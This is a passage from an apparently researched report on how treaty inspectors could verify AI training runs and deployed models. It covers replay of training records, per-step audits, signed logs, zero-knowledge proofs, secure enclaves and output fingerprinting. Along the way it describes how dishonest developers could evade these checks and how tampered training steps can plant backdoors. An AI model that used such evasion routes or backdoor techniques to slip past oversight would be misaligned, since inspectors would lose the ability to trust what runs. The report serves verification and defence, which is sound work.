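The model's memorisation of the data from each stretch of the run should jump at the checkpoint immediately after that stretch. Inspectors can check this just by running the model on 1 per cent of the data. Together, the two defences use 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original run, not counting any replay.

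Choi and colleagues tried these tests on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. They also found the memorisation pattern in public checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. When they joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, the weights jumped at the join, and the model showed no sign of having memorised the data from before it. When they disguised the jump with a series of blends of the two models, the blends lacked the usual memorisation pattern. The memorisation test also detected stretches of training in which they had left out as little as 5 per cent of the declared data.

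Testing a model's memory can't detect undeclared data, because inspectors don't know which text to test for. To find such data, they have to replay the stretch of training in which it was used. Choi and colleagues mixed undeclared computer code, equal to 5 per cent of the data, into a single stretch. The weights moved unusually far in that stretch, which showed where to look, and the replay confirmed the deviation. But a dishonest developer could keep the movement normal by leaving out as much declared data as it adds. It might also make smaller updates to the weights than the record claims during the steps that use undeclared data.

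Choi and colleagues say their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches of training, and small direct edits to the weights. Either could give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. They offer the tests as an "opening proposal" and do not prove that nobody can get around them.

### Why identical runs produce different weights

Even an accurate training record won't match its replay exactly. Computers store decimal numbers to a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven digits, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the chip works from left to right, because it rounds away the 1, but gives 1 if the chip does the subtraction first. A chip splits each large sum among thousands of small processors and may combine their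 results in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. The differences are tiny, but each training step builds on the last, so the results of two otherwise identical runs slowly diverge.

Inspectors therefore have to allow some tolerance. Choi and colleagues compare the gap between the replayed and recorded weights with the distance that training moved them:

Error = distance between replayed and recorded weights ÷ average distance of the two from the previous checkpoint

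To set the limit, inspectors can replay a stretch of honest training several times and see how far apart the results are. If they set it too low, they will accuse honest developers, and if they set it too high, a dishonest developer can hide small changes. Shorter stretches allow a lower limit because the differences have less time to grow, but the developer then has to store more checkpoints.

Engineers can remove the noise by forcing the chips to do their calculations in a fixed order. Any remaining difference would then point to a false record or a fault. This slows training because the chips can't always use their fastest methods and sometimes have to wait for one another. The slowdown depends on the model and the hardware, and negotiators would want measurements from frontier-scale runs before requiring a fixed order.

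Exact repetition also requires inspectors to have the same chips and software as the developer. Replay with a tolerance is less strict, but inspectors still need hardware that can reproduce parts of the run, which may be impossible if the developer uses chips of its own design. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could replay the chosen stretch itself and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. Inspectors would pick one of the shorter stretches and ask for it in finer detail, until they reached one small enough to check themselves. If each round divided the stretch by ten, three rounds would narrow 1,000 steps to one. This reduces the computing inspectors need, but it doesn't improve their chance of catching a false record, because they could pick the wrong piece in any round.

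### Checking every step

Tampering with a single training step can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a dishonest employee secretly replaces some of the examples in a step. When 10 per cent of the examples in one step were false, Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, refused 56 per cent of harmless requests that contained the backdoor's trigger phrase and 8 per cent of those that did not. The result varied widely between attempts. Inspectors who replayed 1 per cent of steps would miss a step like this 99 times out of 100.

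The proposed remedy, Proof-of-Training-Steps, checks each training step as soon as it is finished. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last one turns the result into a prediction. The auditor starts with the weights from just before the step and runs the declared data through the whole model. It then recalculates the changes to the last layer or last few layers and compares them with the developer's. Training calculates changes backwards from the prediction, so the auditor can stop after those layers and skip much of the arithmetic. In the best case, the check took a third as long as the training step.

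Seddik and colleagues tested the method on four models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. For three of them, checking the last layer alone revealed the attack once 10 per cent of the examples were false. For Llama, detection required 50 per cent false examples or a check of more layers. When the employee secretly trained for up to three extra steps, the gap grew and the auditor caught every case. The method worked less well when the auditor checked several honest steps together, because the layers the auditor had left unchanged no longer matched the real ones.

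If checking a step takes a third of the computation used to train it, checking every step of the example run would take 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 77 times the computation used to train GPT-3. Inspectors could check a random sample of steps instead, but they would then miss short deviations again. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the developer. Seddik and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, and say that larger models, pretraining and reinforcement learning still need testing.

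### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which the developer's computers do the replay during the run. Liu and Sharma designed it for academics who don't believe one another's results rather than for treaties, but it avoids the storage problem and most of the burden on the verifier.

A recording program runs alongside the training. At each step, it logs short codes for the data, the optimiser state, and the weights before and after. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so nobody can remove or change an entry without breaking the chain. The weights at the end of one step must also match those at the start of the next, which prevents the developer from swapping in a different model between steps.

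An ordinary hash of billions of weights at every step would be slow, so Liu and Sharma use a faster fingerprint. The program multiplies each table of weights by a much smaller table of fixed random numbers and hashes the result. Changing a few weights changes the fingerprint. To keep it the same, someone would have to adjust many weights so that the effects cancelled out, and widespread changes are easier to catch in a replay.

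After logging each step, the program uses the log entry to generate a random number that decides whether to replay the step. The developer therefore commits to the result before learning whether it will be checked. For about 1 per cent of steps, the program goes back to a temporary copy of the earlier weights, repeats the step on the same chips, and compares the fingerprint, the full optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. Otherwise, it deletes the copy. The verifier later checks the finished log on an ordinary processor, without repeating any of the training.

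Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. At 2.02 billion parameters, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. In tests with 1 per cent replay, the system almost always detected added, removed or substituted data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. It detected added data much better than Choi and colleagues' method did. The detection rates closely matched the theory, which also predicts that a single false step would usually go undetected.

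The example model is about 200 times larger than the largest one tested, and it uses 50,000 chips, while the main experiments used two. If the overhead stayed the same, the 42-day run would take eight days longer. Shavit thought developers would accept a 1 per cent overhead much more readily than 20 per cent. Crashes could be another obstacle. The security argument treats an aborted run as a failed one, because otherwise a cheat could keep trying until no check landed on a false step. Large runs routinely crash and restart, so the rules would have to distinguish real crashes from deliberate aborts.

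The weak point for a treaty is the recording program, which runs on the developer's own machines. The program has to contain secret keys for signing the log. Liu and Sharma protect the keys by obfuscation, which means scrambling the program so that the developer can run it but can't understand it, copy the keys or alter it. They call this protection an engineering assumption. The assumption is reasonable for academics who want a place on a public leaderboard, since few would spend months breaking the program to get a paper accepted.

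The assumption would probably fail against a state. A government could have a team of specialists run copies of the program on simulated hardware and watch everything it did in memory. If they extracted the keys once, they could sign a log of a run that never happened, and the verifier could not tell. Inspectors could allow less time for such an attack by issuing a new version for each run, but the specialists would still have the weeks that the run lasts. Inspectors could also put the program on a sealed machine of their own, but it would still depend on the data it received from the developer's chips.

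Liu and Sharma describe a safer version in which the recording program also produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. Their mathematical security argument assumes this version, but the 19 per cent overhead comes from the obfuscated one, so negotiators can't yet count on having both that speed and that security.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm that a calculation is correct without seeing the private numbers used in it. The developer first makes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the data and weights without revealing them. It then rewrites each training step as a long list of equations and proves that the committed numbers satisfy them all. The proof covers every step rather than a sample, so no false step goes unchecked. It also doesn't rely on a trusted chip or a hidden key on the developer's machine.

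Most of the equations are sums, because multiplying tables of weights means adding up many products. In a common method for checking sums, the verifier sends random challenges, each of which halves the remaining problem. After about 30 rounds, a claim about a billion-term sum is reduced to one the verifier can check directly, and a false claim would almost certainly have led to a contradiction by then. For operations that are hard to write as sums, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table agreed in advance.

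Checking the proof takes seconds or less, but producing it is extremely slow. Haochen Sun and colleagues presented *zkDL* (2023) as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training, and designed it for networks much smaller than today's language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. *zkLLMPoT* avoids this slow computation by proving only how a finished checkpoint scores on a test, so its proof does not show how the developer trained the model.

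Recent work has focused on a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, in which the developer freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on called an adapter. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists two systems for proving this kind of fine-tuning. One of them, VeriLoRA, takes two to four minutes to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) describe the other in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* and claim much faster proofs. Xia and colleagues could find no model size to go with that claim, so it is hard to assess.

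| System | Training that the proof covers | Time to prove one step | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkDL | A network with 10 million parameters | Under 1 second | Liu and Sharma |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, a small image network | About 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | An adapter for a language model of unstated size | 17 to 31 seconds | Akgül and colleagues |
| VeriLoRA | An adapter for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds | Xia and colleagues |

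The times are not directly comparable because the systems differed in hardware, precision and security, but none of the systems is nearly fast enough for a frontier run. If proving the 42-day example run took a thousand times as long as training, the same 50,000 chips would need 115 years. The true figure could be higher, because the thousandfold estimate comes from training adapters, whereas pretraining changes every weight at every step.

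The developer could instead prove a random sample of the training steps. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems that work this way. At the same thousandfold overhead, proving 1 per cent of the steps would still take ten times as much computing as the run itself. The sample would also miss short deviations, as replay does.

Xia and colleagues give several reasons why these proofs take so much computation. AI chips are built for quick, approximate arithmetic, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers, often very long ones. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result. For one adapter training step on a model with 7 billion parameters, these results take up about 2.9 terabytes of memory, so the prover has to work through the model layer by layer. Using faster hardware for one part of the calculation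 tends to make another part the bottleneck. Liu and Sharma cite a 2026 paper by Pierre Peigné and colleagues that argues such proofs are possible for frontier training, but they class it as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

Because the proof needs exact arithmetic, it covers a version of the training that uses whole numbers or numbers with a fixed number of decimal places. A developer that trained in the usual format would end up with slightly different weights, so it would have to use the proof's format for the real run. Akgül and colleagues report that their approximations made the model 2 to 3 per cent worse on a standard measure of text prediction.

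### When the model produces its own training data

The methods so far work best when the developer has all the data before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its attempts during training, so nobody can hash the full dataset in advance and derive a seed from it. Choi and colleagues therefore exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to it. The old forgery becomes possible again, because a developer that knows the current weights can fabricate attempts that move the weights toward any values it chooses.

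Choi and colleagues offer a partial solution for data that arrive in large batches. The developer calculates a new seed for each batch, so it can't choose the order of the data within the batch. But it could still choose what goes into the batch, which is the main opportunity to cheat in reinforcement learning.

To rule this out, the training record would have to include the task for each attempt, the version of the weights that produced the attempt, the random choices made in generating it, all output from outside tools, and the test or grading model that scored it. The record would also have to include the attempts that the developer discarded. Otherwise, the developer could generate thousands of genuine attempts and keep only the ones that taught the model something forbidden.

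Storing all this is feasible. At 4 bytes per token, a trillion tokens of attempts take up 4 terabytes, less than one checkpoint of the example model.

Replaying the attempts is harder. The model writes one token at a time, and a tiny rounding difference can occasionally change which token it picks, after which the rest of the text diverges. Inspectors can't expect to reproduce an attempt unless the hardware repeats its calculations exactly. They could instead feed the recorded text into the recorded weights and check whether the model was likely to have written it. This would expose most text from another source, but a patient developer could still cheat by choosing among the many texts the model might plausibly have written.

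Inspectors also have to reproduce the environment in which the model worked. If the task was to write a program that passes a set of tests, they can keep a copy of the tests and run them again. They can't reproduce the environment if the model searched the live web, a person rated its answers, or a laboratory carried out an experiment.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves, in a standard theoretical model, that no zero-knowledge method can cover all calculations that depend on outside answers like these, even if both sides have far more time than the calculation took. But if the outside source cryptographically signs each answer, efficient zero-knowledge proofs become possible for all such calculations. If a search engine signed its results, for instance, the developer could prove that it had trained on exactly those results. However, a signature is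 only as trustworthy as its owner, and developers run many of their test environments themselves. A signature from one of those environments shows only that the developer vouches for its own data.

AI-generated text raises a similar problem in pretraining. Suppose a developer uses one of its models to write a trillion tokens of textbook-style explanations and declares them as part of the dataset. Inspectors could replay the training perfectly and still not know which model wrote the text, or on whose instructions. To find out, they would need a record of how that model generated the text, the model's own training record, and the same records for any earlier models that wrote its training data. For a ban on self-improvement, this history may matter more than the replay, since a model that writes training data for its successor is helping to build it.

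Nobody in this line of research appears to have demonstrated a complete record of this kind. Liu and Sharma's program could log the attempts as data and confirm that the weights changed accordingly, but it doesn't check whether the model wrote those attempts or whether their scores were genuine.

### What a perfect record would prove

If engineers solved all these problems, a training record would prove that particular weights came from particular data, code and settings. That would establish most of claim 1.A for training, which is that the declared run happened as described. Inspectors could also search the code for steps in which a model graded or rewrote something, and run their own tests on any checkpoint in the record.

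Inspectors would still have to decide whether the training data were harmless. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 170,000 years to read 30 trillion tokens, so inspectors would use automated searches, which find only what someone thought to look for. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the problem of proving that a developer did not use a given dataset. Training Witnesses can partly solve this problem, because its log includes a code for every short run of tokens in the training data. If the codes for a forbidden document are missing from the log, the model did not train on that exact text, but it may have trained on a paraphrase or a translation.

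The record also says nothing about other runs, so inspectors would still need chip counts, sensors, snapshots and informants to find them.

The record also would not show that the model is safe. Developers have the data, code and checkpoints for their own models, but they still have to test those models to find out how they behave.

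## How can inspectors know that the model they test is the model in use?

A test result describes one model, with the instructions, tools and computing time it had during the test. Under a self-improvement red line, inspectors care about the model in use, whether it is working for the public or only inside the developer's organisation. The tested model and the model in use can differ in several ways, some of which don't involve changing the weights.

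| What differs | Example | Would comparing the weights reveal it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | The developer submits an older, weaker model for the test | Yes |
| Later fine-tuning | The developer trains the tested model further on AI research tasks | Yes |
| Quantisation (storing each weight with fewer digits) | A service runs a cheaper 4-bit copy of the tested model | Yes |
| System prompt (the model's standing instructions) and safeguards | The developer's own staff use the model without its usual filters | No |
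| Tools | The tested model could only write text, but the one in use can start training runs | No |
| Computation per answer | The developer lets the model try each task hundreds of times | No |

Extra computation can greatly improve a model's results. A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts, provided that the attempts are independent and the developer can recognise a correct answer.

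Commercial services already run models that differ from the ones they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues, who tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 did not match the weights Meta published. This can also happen by mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that made its model's answers worse for weeks before the company found it.

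A developer that wanted to evade a treaty would submit a weak model for testing while using a stronger one, whereas a commercial service has a reason to replace a good model with a cheap one.

### Public and internal use

Inspectors can query a public model through the same interface that customers use. Scher and Thiergart suggest repeating an earlier test this way to see whether the public model performs like the one that inspectors examined. But inspectors can't use this interface to check models that the developer keeps for its own staff.

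Outsiders can sometimes infer what a hidden model can do from its effects on the economy or on military operations. Scher and Thiergart warn that two important uses, AI development and cyber operations, may be hard to detect this way. AI development includes using a model to improve its successor, which is the use that matters most to the red line.

To check internal use, inspectors have to know about every running copy of the model and check each one. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in a few monitored data centres, with enough security to stop even the developer's own staff from taking a copy. They also suggest, more speculatively, that a monitored central site could compute one layer of the model that every other site would need. This works only if nobody else can reproduce that layer, and a developer that had trained the whole model would presumably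 have a copy of it.

### Committing to the weights

The simplest way to identify a model is a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash of its weights. The developer gives the inspectors the hash before the test, and the inspectors compare it with hashes of the model taken at the end of training, during the test and in daily use.

Replaying the training run would not normally reproduce the hash, because of rounding differences. Inspectors would instead use the replay to check the recorded final checkpoint, and then hash that checkpoint.

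A hash shows only whether two files are identical. A model gets a new hash whether its developer has fixed a spelling habit or retrained it for a month, so inspectors cannot tell from the hash how much the model has changed. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest an audit trail, a protected record of every change, which could show that one model is a slightly altered version of another. They note that developers often change a model between outside testing and public release, and that inspectors could at least limit how much it changes.

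The commitment can also cover other files, such as the system prompt, the safeguards and the list of tools. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes an existing commercial Microsoft service with a public policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its system prompt. Committing to these files doesn't limit the computation used per answer, because a program outside the service could still send the same question hundreds of times and choose the best reply.

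The developer could also commit to one file and load another onto its chips, so inspectors need a way to connect the hash to the calculation the chips perform.

### Testing a model inside sealed hardware

Confidential computing is one way to connect the model inspectors test to the model in use. It uses an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, and the chip uses them to sign statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so that anyone can check the signatures. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software and signs the list of hashes. It also encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key.

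Before a test, the developer and the inspectors each check the signed list. The developer then sends in the weights, the inspectors send in their questions, and the enclave runs only code that both sides have approved. It releases the result and shuts down, so neither side sees what the other sent in. If the enclave also hashes the weights, inspectors can compare that hash with one from the enclave where the model does its ordinary work.

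In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tried this kind of test with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Each side prepared a mock version of its confidential material so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real material. Both sides reviewed and signed the code, which then ran in an enclave on a Microsoft machine with an Nvidia H100 chip. The whole process took 28 minutes. Moving the material, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time reaching agreement, even though they were all on the same call.

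The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a test and carry it out this way. It did not test whether they would trust the enclave with real secrets, because GPT-2 is a public model and the test used five rows of a public biology dataset. The researcher could also see the model's full structure. Since GPT-2 was a stand-in, the pilot could not show whether inspectors had tested a model that Anthropic uses.

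Two years later, Google allowed a similar test of one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the test, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. An outside group, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), tested the model on safety questions that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes this as the step the 2024 pilot had not taken, because both sides now had something to lose.

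The Google pilot still required a good deal of trust. Under the design, either the model would use only openly published functions or a program would confirm that any hidden code could not send data out. Google's engineers found this too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's statement, and both the machine and the model were Google's. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in the company.

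The enclave test was meant to keep test questions out of future training data, and the paper describes no check that the tested weights were the ones Google serves to the public. That check would require running the public service in a second enclave and comparing the two hashes. Treaty inspectors would need at least this check for the public service and for every internal service.

### Can inspectors trust the enclave?

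Trask and colleagues say that an enclave protects its users as long as the company that runs the computer and the company that made the chip do not work together against them. That is a reasonable assumption for two businesses renting a cloud machine, but under a treaty, the state being inspected may control the building and have legal power over the chipmaker. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American, so China would have to believe that the US government had not obtained the companies' keys. American inspectors would have the same worry about enclaves on Chinese chips.

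As with Training Witnesses, a single extracted key would be enough to forge a signed statement. Researchers have already found flaws in such hardware. Scher and Thiergart point out that Nvidia did not design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that current AI chips have had too little real-world testing for anyone to be confident about their security.

Model size is another obstacle. When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, Nvidia's confidential computing worked on only one chip at a time, and the Google pilot also used a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight, so it needs at least ten such chips. Spreading the model over several chips creates new ways for secrets to leak, such as through the timing of messages between chips. Speed is less of a problem, since the enclave slows the chip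 by less than 5 per cent.

Scher and Thiergart's report for MIRI sets three requirements for an authentic evaluation: inspectors must have the right model, both sides must keep their secrets, and the test must measure what it is meant to. They consider the first two nearly solved in theory for simple tests. In 2024 they estimated it would take one to four years to be able to prove that the same model was trained, tested and used, though it could take longer if existing chips have flaws that can't be repaired. They are much less optimistic about the third requirement, which depends on the science of testing rather than on security.

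Without secure chips, inspectors could sit beside the developer's researchers during the test, repeat some of the developer's own tests, or run the model in a data centre that both sides trust. A trusted data centre would protect both sides' secrets, but it would not show that the developer had delivered the right model. A government could also steal the model and test it itself. Every method except theft needs the developer to take part, but a good method should work even if the developer is dishonest.

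Enclaves work best for a fixed list of questions. A thorough test may involve fine-tuning the model or examining its internal calculations. The two sides would then have to agree in advance on exactly what the inspectors' code may do and which results may leave the enclave. Scher and Thiergart think having inspectors in a trusted data centre might be more practical for such tests.

### Proving a score without revealing the weights

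zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, replaces trust in a chip with a zero-knowledge proof of the score that committed weights achieve on a test. It works as follows.

1. The inspector and the developer agree on the structure of the model and a rule for scoring it. The inspector also states which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the weights. The commitment includes random numbers, because otherwise an inspector who guessed part of the weights could confirm the guess.
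3. The inspector chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the texts, and sends the score together with commitments to the model's intermediate results.
5. The developer proves the score by working backwards through the model. For each layer, it proves that the output follows from the committed weights and the output of the layer below, until it reaches the inspector's texts.
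6. The inspector checks that the steps fit together and that the score is in the acceptable range.

The order prevents the developer from preparing the model for the test. If the developer saw the texts first, it could train a special version to get the desired score, but by step 3 it can no longer change the weights. Liang and colleagues calculate that the chance of a false score passing is about 1 in 2^127.

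For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds on one Nvidia A100. At 13 billion parameters it took 131 seconds. The inspector's check took less than half a second in each case. Liang and colleagues got these times by measuring the main types of calculation in the model separately, on artificial numbers, and adding up the results. For the larger models, they also estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes. The totals are therefore a forecast of how long it would take to produce and check a complete proof.

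The proof applies to a quantised copy of the model that uses whole numbers. If the developer runs the original, inspectors have to confirm separately that the two behave alike. The test texts were also only 512 tokens long, or about 400 words. zkLLMPoT can prove how well a model predicts a text or answers a set question, but this is weak evidence of what the model would do in a long research project, where it may work for hours, write and run programs, and respond to what happens. The developer also sees the test texts, which an enclave would have hidden, so inspectors need new ones each time.

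zkLLMPoT does not prove the training steps, despite being titled a proof of training, so it takes the same amount of computation however long the training took. Inspectors therefore learn nothing about the data, whether an AI system ran the training, or whether a human approved it. Negotiators face the same trade-off when they decide whether to verify the training run or the model.

### Checking the outputs of the model in use

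Enclaves and zkLLMPoT can each show that particular weights received a particular score. To find out whether those weights are also the ones in everyday use, inspectors can sample real outputs and check which model produced them.

Karvonen and colleagues make this check precise by controlling the model's random choices. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the program adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. If the developer generates the noise from an agreed seed, inspectors can recreate it. They feed the recorded text into a trusted copy of the model and see which token it would have picked at each point. This is faster than generating the text again because the model can process all the tokens at once.

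More than 98 per cent of tokens matched in honest use, and most of the rest differed only because of rounding. When a service secretly ran a 4-bit copy of the model, 300 tokens were enough to expose it. Given a sample from each version, the method ranked the 4-bit sample as more suspicious over 99.9 per cent of the time. Small deviations were harder to detect when the inspectors used a different type of chip from the developer, because this made the differences in honest use larger.

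The replay would also reveal changes to the system prompt or tools, as long as the log included all of the model's input. But inspectors need a trusted copy of the weights, which a developer won't want to hand over, so the replay would have to run in an enclave or a jointly guarded data centre. Inspectors also have to prevent the developer from trying many random seeds until one produces a convenient answer.

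Other researchers have looked for ways to identify a model without its weights or a shared seed, mainly to protect customers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) measures the accuracy of two such tests, LLMmap and MET. LLMmap identifies a model by its characteristic answers, while MET compares the overall pattern of outputs with that of the claimed model. *CertClaim* (2026) covers services that write code, and *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) covers services that switch models in the middle of a conversation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses verifiable computation to check individual requests.

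| Method | Violation | Detected | Honest cases wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLMmap, in *Real Money, Fake Models* | A different model | 95% | 3% |
| MET, in *Real Money, Fake Models* | A different model | 81% | 4.7% |
| *CertClaim* | A different model in a coding service | 100% in most settings, 80% in one | 0 to 7.1% |
| *Contagious Fingerprints* | A switch of model, after four audited replies | 89 to 95% | 2 to 7% |
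| *IMMACULATE* | One request to a different model | Over 40% | Under 0.001% |
| *IMMACULATE* | One request to a quantised copy | At least 1.3% | Under 0.001% |

False alarms would be damaging in a treaty, where each one is an accusation against a government. *CertClaim* reports that earlier methods with high detection rates wrongly accused between 51 and 83 per cent of honest coding services. A false-alarm rate of a few per cent is a large improvement, but inspectors who audited 100 honest services would still accuse several of them. Inspectors would therefore have to treat a failed test as a reason to look more closely.

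A developer might also use its undeclared model for only a few requests. If one request in 1,000 went to that model, and inspectors recognised each of these requests 40 per cent of the time, as in the results for *IMMACULATE*, they would have to check about 5,800 random requests for a 90 per cent chance of finding one. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, those checks would have about a 6 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The false-alarm rate is an extrapolation, because the experiments included only a few thousand honest requests.

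Inspectors should take their sample from real work after it is finished. If they sent their own questions instead, a developer that recognised them could pass them to the declared model, an attack that *CertClaim* also considers. For internal use, the developer has to keep a complete log of requests, and inspectors have to compare it with what the chips did, because the developer could otherwise leave some requests out. This comparison also helps to rule out hidden training on chips that are supposed to run only a finished model.

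Cryptographic proofs could show which model produced an output without revealing the weights, but they are far too slow for routine use. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a trial with Llama-2-70B. Preparing the commitment took 5.4 hours, and each output then took 13.9 hours, though checking the proof took 46 seconds. To save time, the system divided the calculation into 163 pieces and proved five of them, so a developer that falsified one piece would escape detection about 97 per cent of the time. Inspectors could reserve such proofs for a few disputed outputs.

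### How often would inspectors have to test again?

Every change to the weights creates a model that inspectors have not tested. If a developer updated its model every day and a full test took two weeks, the results would apply to a version that was already 14 updates old.

An agreement could require a new commitment for every update. An ordinary hash takes little time, and even the more elaborate commitment in zkLLMPoT takes only 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, a single A100 would need 14 to 16 hours for a model with 400 billion parameters, and several chips could share the work. Inspectors would then have a record of each version, but could fully test only some of them.

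Inspectors could repeat the full test once the developer had trained the model further by more than an agreed amount. Even a threshold of 1 per cent of the original computation would allow the model in the earlier example more further training than GPT-3 received in total. A much smaller fine-tuning run could teach the model a new research skill, so inspectors would also need a short test for every version. A new tool, a weaker safeguard or a large increase in computation per answer should also trigger a full test, even if the hash stays the same.

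Surprise tests would make it riskier to use an untested version for a short time. If inspectors came at random moments, on average once every 30 days, a version in use for 14 days would have a probability of e^(−14/30), or about 63 per cent, of going uninspected. With an average of one visit a week, that probability would fall to about 14 per cent.

A treaty could reduce inspectors' work by setting stricter rules for AI research than for other uses. The developer could update its public chatbot every day, but could use only fixed, fully tested versions to write training code, generate training data or grade attempts for the next model. Inspectors would then need to run a full test only when the developer wanted to use a new version for research. Between full tests, they would check the hashes and a sample of internal outputs to make sure that no other version was being used for research.

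## What can tests show about a model's capabilities and behaviour?

If inspectors have the right model, with the weights, tools and instructions that the developer actually uses, what they should test for depends on what the treaty requires. The treaty may limit capability, so the developer must promise that the model cannot improve AI systems unaided. It may instead limit behaviour. The model may then have that ability, but the developer must promise that the model does not use it without permission.

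Inspectors test capability by asking the model to do AI research and helping it perform as well as possible. They test behaviour by giving the model an opportunity to break a rule and watching whether it does. A model that could build its successor but always waited for approval would violate a limit on capability but comply with a limit on behaviour.

### Why a success tells inspectors more than a failure

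A test can show that a model is able to do a task if the model completes it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building as its hardest hacking test. Unlike AISI's earlier tests, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route in, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would find a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts.

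Inspectors still have to work out what the success proves. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which Zero Energy was easier than a real target. For example, nobody was on duty to respond to the attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting point than AISI intended. A model can also succeed through memory rather than skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a hacking task in which GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, could not exploit the flaw it was given but recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used that.

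A failure is harder to interpret than a success. The fastest of the 12 successful runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so all 12 would have failed if AISI had stopped them at five hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but it might have succeeded with more time or better tools. AISI therefore treats its results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

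Elicitation narrows the gap between what a model can do and what it does in a test. Sometimes a model scores below its ability because it refuses to answer. On a test of faults in biology procedures, GPT-6 Astra scored 48 per cent, or 63 per cent after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. Developers can avoid this problem by giving evaluators a version that doesn't refuse.

Inspectors can also allow a model more attempts and more computation. AISI found that raising the limit on computation changed how capable AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) appeared to be, and how fast the most advanced models appeared to be improving.

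Inspectors can probe a model more deeply by training it further. They fine-tune it on correct solutions to tasks like those in the test, then give it new tasks. If the score jumps after a handful of examples, the model almost certainly had the ability already, because so few examples could hardly have taught it. If the score climbs slowly over thousands of examples, the inspectors may have taught the model something new. They would still learn that the developer could do the same, but they would no longer be measuring the model that the developer submitted.

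A workable limit on capability would therefore have to specify how much effort inspectors put into testing. It might require the model to score below a given level after inspectors had spent a month and 10^22 FLOP trying to raise the score. The developer would have longer, and could keep improving its tools after the inspectors left. Outside evaluators today often get much less than a month. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days.

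### Tests of AI research ability

OpenAI uses five tests to judge how far a model could contribute to AI research.

| Test | What the model has to do | How OpenAI scores it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal Research Debugging | Find real faults in OpenAI's experiments that took its researchers hours or days to fix | Share of 41 problems solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed compared with a baseline |
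| NanoGPT | Speed up the training of a small language model on one H100 chip | Share of the baseline training time saved |
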